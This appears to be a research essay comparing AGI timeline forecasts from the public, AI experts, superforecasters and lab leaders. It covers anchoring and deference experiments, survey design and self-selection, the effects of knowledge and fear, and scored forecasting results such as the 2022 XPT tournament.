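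In December 2023, a Google video seemed to show its Gemini model talking with someone about drawings and objects as they appeared on a table, but the company told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and written prompts. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots mingled with guests and served drinks. Bloomberg reported that people were remotely controlling some of the robots' actions.

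Viewers who took these scenes at face value would have overestimated how independently the machines could act. Nobody seems to have surveyed them, so it is unknown whether they also began to expect AGI sooner, or whether those who later learned the truth returned to their earlier views.

Even an unstaged demonstration usually leaves out the failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in loading a dishwasher half the time. If its makers film four attempts, they have a 94% chance of at least one success to publish (1 − 0.5⁴). Viewers can't learn the robot's 50% success rate from that video, as they could from a benchmark. People who see only videos will tend to think that robots are more reliable than they are, and so closer to doing people's jobs.

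Using AI might correct this impression, because users run into its mistakes, but the evidence is thin. In the 2021 wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), before ChatGPT, owning a robotic or AI device did not predict people's forecasts about sentient AI. The devices were things like robot vacuums, though, which give their owners little reason to think about sentience. Exposure to science fiction, news and other material about AI predicted people's answers to seven of the nine forecasting questions. That is compatible with the availability heuristic, since a film can make intelligent machines as easy to picture as a product can. But people who already expect such machines may also seek out more stories about them.

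In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that the Prolific sample, which had more experience with chatbots, was less likely than the usual sample to think sentient AI already existed. It was somewhat more likely to think sentient AI was possible, at 41% compared with 35%. Experience with chatbots might make people less impressed by current systems without making them doubt future ones. But the two samples also differed in education, income, politics and religion, so experience may not be the reason.

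### Does the public notice steady progress?

The public may notice major launches but miss the steady progress between them. If so, its forecasts would have moved in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and constantly in the news, and changed little since, while people who follow benchmarks kept revising theirs. The LEAP results fit this pattern, and so do the forecasts for METR's time horizon, because the public expected a rapid increase during 2026 and then very slow growth for a decade.

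Americans' opinions of what AI can do have also changed slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as people, not better. On every task Gallup asked about in both years, Americans still rated AI below people.

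People rate AI more generously when the question is vague. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33% said AI could think better than the average person and 29% said it was worse. People may get their general impression that AI is clever mostly from chatbots, which nearly everyone has seen or heard about. Judging whether AI drives well takes more specific knowledge, and few people have ridden in a driverless car. The public similarly forecasts early dates for AGI when it is left undefined and cautious ones for measurable outcomes.

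People may also see AI improving without feeling that it matters much to them. In Quinnipiac University's polls, 21% of Americans said in April 2025 that AI affected their daily lives a lot. The figure was still 21% eleven months later, even though the share using AI for research had risen sharply.

This evidence doesn't establish that the public's timelines respond to launches but not to steady progress. Small changes in opinion could equally mean that the public reacts little to either. The only sign of a jump after ChatGPT is the fall in the AIMS median, which may be partly due to the new answer codes. Pollsters could test this by asking a new sample of people each month what year they expect AI to reach a defined milestone. If only launches affect expectations, the dates people give would move in the months after a launch and stay flat otherwise.

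## Do people anchor on the dates that famous figures give?

The heads of the leading AI companies often give dates for AGI, most of them before 2030, and their forecasts make headlines. These dates could influence other people's estimates through anchoring or deference. People anchor when their estimate shifts toward a number they saw first, even if it is irrelevant. They defer when they adopt someone else's view because they think that person knows better.

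### How anchoring and deference work

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

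One measure of an anchor's strength is the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

A result of 0 would mean the wheel had no effect, and 1 would mean estimates differed by as much as the wheel's numbers. If anchors affected AGI forecasts as strongly, people who had just seen "3 years" and people who had just seen "30 years" would give medians about ten years apart (0.36 × 27). A real headline could have a much weaker effect, because people may have read it weeks before anyone asks for their forecast.

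How much people defer to a claim depends on who makes it. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on several topics, including whether it was already feasible to build a nuclear submarine. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics, a net 23% of students moved toward the article's position when they thought its source was trustworthy, compared with 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later, this difference had disappeared. Students seemed to remember the claims better than who had made them.

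Distrust of the speaker should reduce deference more than anchoring. A number from a wheel of fortune changed people's estimates even though a wheel has no expertise, so a distrusted executive's date should also work as an anchor. But few people are likely to defer to that executive, at least while they remember where the date came from.

Among people who follow AI closely, deference is often deliberate. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* includes sample statements for people who have borrowed a forecast. In one, the speaker defers to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on AI timelines, because she seems to have thought about the question most. This can be sensible for each person, but it makes agreement within a group less informative, because ten people who copy one forecaster add nothing to that person's forecast.

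### The dates lab leaders have given

| Leader | Statement | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | Probably 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence, without a precise definition | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly as early as 2026, but it could take much longer |
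| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | More than a 50% chance before 2028 |

Musk made his forecast in a post on X, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores it as a miss. Altman gave his in the essay *The Intelligence Age*, and Amodei gave his in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's phrase is vague enough to cover several years, since 2,000 days after his essay's publication falls in March 2030 and 3,000 days after falls in December 2032.

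Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, which Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, takes to mean 2028 or 2029. Hassabis's forecasts have shortened quickly. In August 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

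In his latest estimate, Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower standard than Hassabis's. In an earlier interview, Legg described "full AGI", which would cover all of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. By that estimate, if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

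Hassabis's definition of AGI is much closer to full AGI. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The two DeepMind founders may therefore disagree by several years about when full AGI will arrive, unless Legg has since shortened the gap he expects between minimal and full AGI. Someone who remembers only the years in the headlines would think they agree.

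OpenAI's executives have also given conflicting impressions. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Fried reports that when the company released the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year. In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) reports that Legg thought it was premature to say anyone had achieved AGI.

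### Should anyone defer to them?

80,000 Hours argues that lab leaders' forecasts deserve some weight because the leaders know the technology well and can see the next generation of systems before anyone else. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that their recent forecasts were also fairly good, only a little too early.

But seeing unreleased models helps more in forecasting the near future than later years. OpenAI held back Astra for extra safety testing, so its staff knew what the model could do before the public did. That gave them an advantage in predicting what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. To forecast 2030, they still had to judge whether progress would continue at the same rate, which was much less certain.

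Leaders also have financial reasons to name early dates, since investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Reaching AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Brockman said in September that this was no longer the case and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term.

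Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can be good publicity because they advertise how powerful the technology is. Publicity is a weaker explanation when leaders ask for limits on their own companies. However, a proposal for all the leading companies to slow down together is only modest evidence of sincerity, because each company would give up less than if it slowed down alone.

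Self-selection would produce early dates even if every leader were honest. Legg wrote on his blog in December 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, that he expected human-level AGI around 2028, so the current AI boom can't explain his date. But people who expect AGI fairly soon are the most likely to found such companies, so agreement among founders is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of randomly chosen researchers.

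### Do the public's dates follow the leaders' dates?

The American public's two-year median for AGI in the 2023 AIMS supplement looks close to the dates that lab leaders give today. But respondents answered in mid-2023, so any dates they copied from well-known figures must be ones they had heard by then.

Most of the prominent forecasts at the time were later than the public's. In May 2023 Hassabis said AGI could be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, estimated that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. OpenAI's leaders wrote that AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years. Amodei did say in an August podcast that a model might seem like a well-educated person in conversation within two or three years, but the survey had ended by then.

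Anchoring on those forecasts can't easily explain the two-year median either. An anchor pulls estimates toward itself, so if a forecast of 5 to 20 years had any effect on people inclined to say two, it should have made their answers later. Some respondents may have seen shorter forecasts elsewhere, but a simpler explanation for such an early date is that AIMS didn't define AGI and respondents had a loose idea of what it means.

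When the question is precise, the public gives later dates than the leaders do, so it can't simply be copying them. In spring 2026, LEAP's public panelists did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037. Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities by 2029, and such a system should be able to do those tasks. LEAP's experts can't simply be copying the leaders either, since they put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

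A weaker pull is still possible. Suppose the public would have said 2042 for the eight-hour tasks without hearing any leader's forecast, and headlines about 2028 then moved its answer 36% of the way toward that year. The public's median would be 2037, which is what LEAP found. We can't tell from the median alone whether this happened, because we don't know what people would have said without the headlines.

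The current figures given in LEAP's questions may also anchor people more strongly than anything in the news. If people stay close to those figures, their forecasts will be cautious regardless of what they have heard from Altman or Musk.

Some evidence also suggests that the public doesn't simply defer to researchers. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's median date for AI with subjective experience was 15 years later than the date it thought researchers would give. But people may see little reason to trust AI researchers on this particular topic.

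### Trust in the companies

Few Americans trust AI companies. In the 2023 AIMS surveys, the Sentience Institute found that 23% trusted them to put safety before profit, and 27% trusted an AI's creators to keep control of it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 3% of Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, 21% somewhat, 29% not much, and 45% not at all.

These polls don't measure trust in the leaders' forecasts, so they don't show that the leaders' dates have little influence on most Americans, even if people defer only to those they trust. A customer may doubt that a car dealer's price is fair and still believe the dealer about when next year's model will arrive.

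In another September poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% said the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Only 24% in Quinnipiac's poll had at least some trust in the leaders, so if both polls are about right, at least a quarter of Americans think the warnings are sincere but have little or no trust in the people giving them. They might take a leader's date seriously, or think the leader is sincere but wrong.

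### An experiment on AGI dates

No published experiment seems to have shown people a date for AGI and then measured how it changed their own forecasts. Researchers could run one by giving everyone the same definition of HLMI and randomly assigning each person to see a forecast of either 3 or 30 years. They would tell some participants that the number came from a random-number generator, others that it came from a researcher they had earlier rated as trustworthy, and the rest that it came from an executive they had rated as untrustworthy. Everyone would then give their own estimate.

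| Stated source of the number | If only anchoring matters | If only deference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | Estimates move toward the number | No effect |
| Trusted researcher | Estimates move toward the number | Estimates move toward the number |
| Distrusted executive | Estimates move toward the number | Little or no effect |

If both matter, all three sources should have an effect, with the trusted researcher's the largest. A group that saw no number would show what dates people give unprompted. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasts, and whether the executive's date becomes more influential as people forget who gave it.

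The experiment would need to include AI researchers and forecasters as well as the public, because anchoring can help explain the gap between these groups only if it affects them differently. If headlines about 2028 made everyone's forecast five years earlier, the gap would stay the same.

### Belief in danger and belief in a date

Prominent figures may have more influence on whether people think AI is dangerous than on when they expect it to arrive. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman studied Twitter messages from 2007 to 2018 and argued that public statements by experts, rather than actual disasters, had led people to associate AI with existential risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites their work as evidence that experts significantly influence public views of AI's risks.

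Pollsters could look for such an effect after a series of warnings in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, a senior safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Amodei then called on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea, Landymore reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

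Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico between September 13 and 15. It found that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. In a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% had said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

That ten-point difference doesn't show that the warnings worked, because the September question was easier to agree with. A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction could call it a moderate risk without calling it likely. Quinnipiac's September poll also repeated a question from March, and the result had hardly changed, with 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

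None of these results show when people expect dangerous AI to exist. The safety researcher's warning included both a probability and a ten-year limit, and people may have believed in the danger without believing it would arrive within ten years.

A survey at Harvard University has the same limitation. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk there in March 2026. Physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares compare 89 attendees' answers before and after the event. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

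The median exaggerates the change because it is based on the midpoints of the broad ranges attendees chose from. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Among the 15 who knew little about the topic beforehand, nine gave a higher estimate afterward and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

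Newcomers may have deferred to Soares or found his arguments convincing. Some may also have felt pressure to agree after his talk, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard the same arguments from an unknown speaker, and attendees had chosen to come to a talk about AI killing everyone. Kestin and Soares did not ask when attendees expected superhuman AI, so even those who became much more worried may not have changed their timelines.

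## Does the gap reflect knowledge, or who answers and how?

AI researchers know more about AI than the public does, which could explain why the two groups give different dates. If so, members of the public who know more about AI should answer more like researchers, giving later dates than other people for AGI when it is left undefined and expecting faster progress on measurable outcomes such as LEAP's. Surveys offer only weak support for this, and how people come to take part may matter as much as what they know.

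### Education and self-rated knowledge

Fors Connolly and colleagues expected more educated Swedes to give earlier dates. They also expected knowledge of AI to affect beliefs about when AI will transform society more than beliefs about whether it will. Respondents rated their own knowledge on a four-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the dates. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, and a positive figure means people with more of the trait tended to give later dates.

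| Trait | Date for AI doing all jobs | Date for uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Being male | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Greater age | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| More self-rated knowledge | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Superintelligence dates had a statistically significant correlation only with age and knowledge. Education and gender did not correlate significantly with the dates for any of the survey's six scenarios. Older people also gave earlier dates for mass unemployment (a correlation of −0.13).

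Age may partly explain the result for knowledge, because older Swedes rated their knowledge lower (a correlation of −0.31). Adjusting for age reduces the correlation between knowledge and later superintelligence dates from 0.14 to about 0.09, if age and knowledge are as closely linked among people who expect superintelligence as in the whole sample. Only about 320 people gave a date for superintelligence, so chance could produce a correlation of 0.09. Fors Connolly and colleagues also calculated 24 correlations between traits and dates and found three that were significant, when about one would be significant by chance.

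Swedes' knowledge was more clearly linked to what they expected of AI than to when they expected it. People who rated their knowledge highly had 2.8 times the odds of belonging to the study's optimistic group rather than its skeptical one. The timing results exclude everyone who answered "never".

A technical degree is a rough measure of knowledge, but it doesn't depend on people's opinion of themselves. In GovAI's 2018 survey, 195 of the 2,000 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering. They gave a median 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, and everyone else gave 54%. For 2068, the medians were 73% and 88%. The graduates were closer to researchers, as we would expect if knowledge explained the gap, but researchers put the 50% date decades later.

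### Tested knowledge

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that included a test of whether they knew which of 16 things AI could already do. The firm put the 24% who got at least 12 right in a high-knowledge group, and the 15% who got seven or fewer right in a low-knowledge group. Many people knew that AI can translate correctly and can't feel genuine emotions, but just under half knew that it can deceive humans.

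Respondents also said whether they thought expert-level AI and superhuman AI would be developed or prevented. Expert-level AI would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Group | Expert-level AI will be developed | Superhuman AI will be developed |
|---|---|---|
| High test score | 86% | 77% |
| Moderate test score | 74% | 66% |
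| Low test score | 59% | 54% |
| Say they have no knowledge | 65% | 57% |
| Say they have a basic understanding | 76% | 70% |
| Say they have a working knowledge | 78% | 70% |
| Say they have advanced or expert knowledge | 71% | 59% |

Belief in advanced AI rose steadily with test scores but not with self-ratings. A quarter of respondents who called themselves advanced or expert thought expert-level AI would be prevented, compared with 8% of high scorers. Self-ratings may be a poor guide to knowledge, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the Swedish correlations. Use of AI tools is no better a guide, since high scorers used them about as much as adults overall.

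The test partly measures faith in AI's abilities, because someone who believes AI can do a great deal can, without knowing much, correctly answer the items on things it can already do. People with that faith will naturally expect advanced AI. High scorers were also older and more educated than low scorers. The table covers whether AI will reach these levels, so high scorers could be more confident that it will without expecting it sooner.

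Researchers may also know less about AGI than their jobs suggest. nablatheta's blog post *My hobby* describes stopping 38 people at NeurIPS 2024, a leading AI conference, and asking what "AGI" stands for; only 63% knew. The sample is tiny, and people can understand machine learning well without following debates about its future. But ESPAI recruits authors from conferences like this one, and their technical knowledge may not help much with a question about AGI.

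Researchers and the public also disagree about what AI needs in order to do certain jobs. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on their list that a majority of researchers thought required it. Someone who thinks a therapist must have feelings, and doesn't expect AI to have them until 2050, has no reason to expect AI therapists before then. This could lead the public to forecast later dates than researchers for some jobs, although nobody has tested whether it does.

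### Effort and forecasting skill

Careless answers could also help explain the gap between the public and experts. Murphy and colleagues checked for this in LEAP using accuracy scores that some public panelists had earned in other forecasting studies. If the public's forecasts were slower because some people were careless or confused, panelists with good records should have expected more progress than those with bad ones.

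More accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower forecasts. Less accurate forecasters tended to give higher forecasts for driverless taxis, drug discovery, electricity use and the chance of AI helping to solve a famous mathematics problem, while more accurate forecasters tended to give higher ones for investment in AI and the use of AI companions. All the correlations between accuracy and forecasts were between −0.2 and 0.27, and even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how people's forecasts rank.

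This makes it unlikely that a few bad forecasters created the gap. For driverless taxis, leaving out the least accurate people would probably lower the public's forecast and widen the gap with experts. Murphy and colleagues had already removed 35 members of the public who rushed through the surveys and barely explained their answers.

The check can't rule out that good and bad forecasters both lack knowledge about AI, since a person can do well in other studies and still know little about it. Everyone with an accuracy score had completed earlier forecasting work, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who would never agree to such a task.

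Time spent doesn't explain the pattern well either. The median superforecaster took 90 minutes per survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. If working longer led people to expect more progress, superforecasters should have given the highest forecasts, but they gave the lowest on driverless taxis.

### Disagreement within the public

Differences between people make up 63% of the total variation in the public's forecasts and 51% in the experts'. The public's higher share could mean that its members disagree more with one another, or that each of them is surer of their own answer. The forecasts for driverless taxis in 2030 show how hard it is to tell:

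| Share of US ride-hailing trips | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of people's median forecasts | 10–40% | 5–29% |
| Typical person's own lower and upper quartiles | 8–35% | 5–20% |
| Variation due to differences between people | 47% | 66% |

In percentage points, the public's medians were slightly less spread out than the experts' (24 points against 30), but the typical member of the public gave a much narrower range than the typical expert (15 points against 27). By this measure, the public's higher share comes from greater confidence rather than greater disagreement. People who knew how little they knew should have given wide ranges. Some may have picked a number and stayed close to it.

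In relative terms, the public's forecasts differ more than the experts' do. The upper end of the middle half is almost six times the lower end among the public and four times among experts, while individual ranges are about equally wide. This may be the fairer comparison because the public's forecasts are lower overall. The middle half of the public's forecasts runs from 5% to 29%, so a survey that reached different members of the public could get a quite different median.

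### Who takes part

LEAP found its public panelists by inviting about 2,600 people who had worked hard on earlier projects lasting several weeks. It later sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people without college degrees. Weighting can't remove the effects of practice. The panelists may have learned to keep their forecasts close to past data, which would make them more cautious than Americans in general. LEAP would then overstate the gap between the public and experts, who forecast faster progress. But the panelists may also know more about AI than other Americans, and if that makes them answer more like experts, LEAP understates the gap.

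Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey, recruited by text message and through an online panel, gave much earlier dates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The survey's description of expert-level AI included doing original research from start to finish and running multi-year business plans. An AI that could do all this should also manage eight-hour software tasks, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's public did not expect AI to do those reliably until 2037.

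These Americans had a description of the technology and still gave early dates, so a lack of definitions can't fully explain the public's early dates. But the description may have encouraged those dates. Respondents read that several companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. LEAP's panelists saw historical data instead, which may have encouraged caution. The two surveys therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from who answered and how much from what they read.

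Polls about superhuman AI differ almost as much. nablatheta paid a polling service to describe superhuman AI to Americans and ask whether it was possible. In mid-2025, 25% said it was, and about half a year later 35% did. Between those two polls, the Bryson Gillette survey found that 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed. Anyone who expects it to be developed should also think it possible, so at least as many people should have said it was possible.

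Researchers also choose whether to answer surveys, and those who expect AGI soon may be more eager to take one about it. That would make ESPAI's dates too early and understate the gap between researchers and the Americans who expect AGI within a few years. In LEAP, the same bias would make experts' forecasts of progress too fast and exaggerate their gap with the public.

Only about 7% of the experts LEAP identified through its main sources completed a survey. The rate was highest among policy specialists (11%) and lowest among industry staff (3.5%). Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered, while people with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented. If both groups expect fast progress, these imbalances would bias the results in opposite directions. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both and their results barely changed, but they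 couldn't correct for how interested people were in the future of AI.

Superforecasters had less opportunity to self-select, since 60 of the 67 LEAP invited take part. Their bias is more likely to come from how they earned the title. In geopolitics, it is often wise to bet that little will change over a few months, and people who excel at such questions may underestimate a technology that improves quickly. Their low forecast for driverless taxis in 2025 fits this explanation. But by spring 2026 they expected faster progress on software tasks than the experts did, so a background in geopolitics doesn't always make people more cautious.

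### Fear, hope and dates

The public is more worried about AI than experts are, and worry might affect forecasts. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares 1,100 German adults with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Both groups rated whether statements about AI would come true within the next ten years, on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". The figures below are average ratings, converted to a scale from −100 to 100.

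| In ten years, AI… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 |
| independently drives cars | 60 | 69 |
| contributes to solving complex social problems | 12 | 6 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 |

The public gave higher ratings to several frightening outcomes, while experts gave higher ratings to benefits such as better health. But fear and hope don't explain every difference, since experts were also more inclined to expect AI to destroy many jobs and to favor certain groups of people. Across all 71 statements, experts' ratings averaged 25 and the public's averaged 13.

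Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts judged each one, and gaps of 10 or 20 points could be due to chance. The public's answers also tended to be nearer the middle of the scale. People who are unsure may choose an answer near the middle, which would raise their rating for something experts consider almost impossible, such as the destruction of humanity. Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the public's ratings of loneliness and loss of control, which people on average thought would happen.

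Experts who saw more benefit in AI thought the statements more likely to come true (a correlation of 0.40). Perceived risk had no significant link to their ratings. Hope may raise experts' expectations, but people who expect AI to work well also have good reason to think it useful. Among the public, those who saw more risk (0.21) or more benefit (0.14) tended to rate the statements as more likely. Whether people felt positive or negative about AI overall made no significant difference.

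These ratings mix how likely an outcome is with how soon it would happen. Suppose one person sees a 90% chance that AI will eventually escape human control, but only a 20% chance that it will do so within ten years. Another sees a 30% chance that it will ever escape, and expects any escape to happen within ten years. The second person would give the higher rating despite thinking escape much less likely overall.

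The Swedish survey's two-step questions keep the two apart:

| Development | Expect it at all | Expect it within ten years, among those who expect it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 68% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 40% | 50% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 39% | 72% |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 69% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 34% | 28% |

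About as many Swedes expected mass unemployment as expected much better living standards, but those who expected unemployment thought it would come sooner. Fear may have led them to give earlier dates, but people also expected medical breakthroughs soon, and they gave the latest dates for uncontrollable superintelligence, perhaps the most frightening item on the list.

Dreksler and colleagues' survey is further evidence that a more fearful group need not give earlier dates. The public and researchers gave the same median date for AI with subjective experience, although the public was more worried about it. 59% of the public thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience, compared with 46% of researchers, and 41% said developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17% of researchers.

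## Whose forecasts of AI have been closer to what happened?

In the few scored comparisons, AI experts have predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters, and both have usually underestimated it. Fewer of the public's AI forecasts have been scored, and the early results are slightly worse. AGI is a poor test for now because people disagree about whether it has arrived, so the evidence comes from narrower forecasts, such as how well a model would do on a mathematics exam.

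### Predictions since the 1950s

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass as human with 30% of the people who questioned it. Armstrong and Sotala (*How We're Predicting AI*, 2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI written since the 1950s. Ninety-five of them said when AI would reach roughly human cognitive abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala converted each of these to a median date. Forecasters most often expected such AI in 15 to 25 years, which supports the old joke that it is always about 20 years away. The data did not support another joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die.

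Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, but they had misread a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database didn't record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used described how people arrived at their predictions. In that column, 62 of the 95 entries were labelled "expert authority", which covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on an expert's view. Experts who gave an argument or a model were counted as "non-experts". Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

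Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. AGI researchers expected AI soonest, and people outside these fields were the most skeptical. Those outsiders cared enough about AI to publish a prediction, so we can infer little from their predictions about what ordinary adults expected.

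The database also can't show which group forecast best. By 2012, a 1970 prediction that AI was 20 years away had failed, but no prediction that it was more than 75 years away had reached its date. Published predictions may also misrepresent what experts believed. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but people remember the bold predictions.

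### The 2022 tournament

The best test scored so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first worked alone. They then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and the organizers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timeline forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, they also rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

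By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
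| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every benchmark. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no events, all of which happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58 (lower is better). Always answering 50%, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have scored 0.25. But if none of the four events had happened, always answering 50% would have scored much worse than either group's forecasts.

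Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, which helps explain why they had no clear lead overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tons and experts 600,000.

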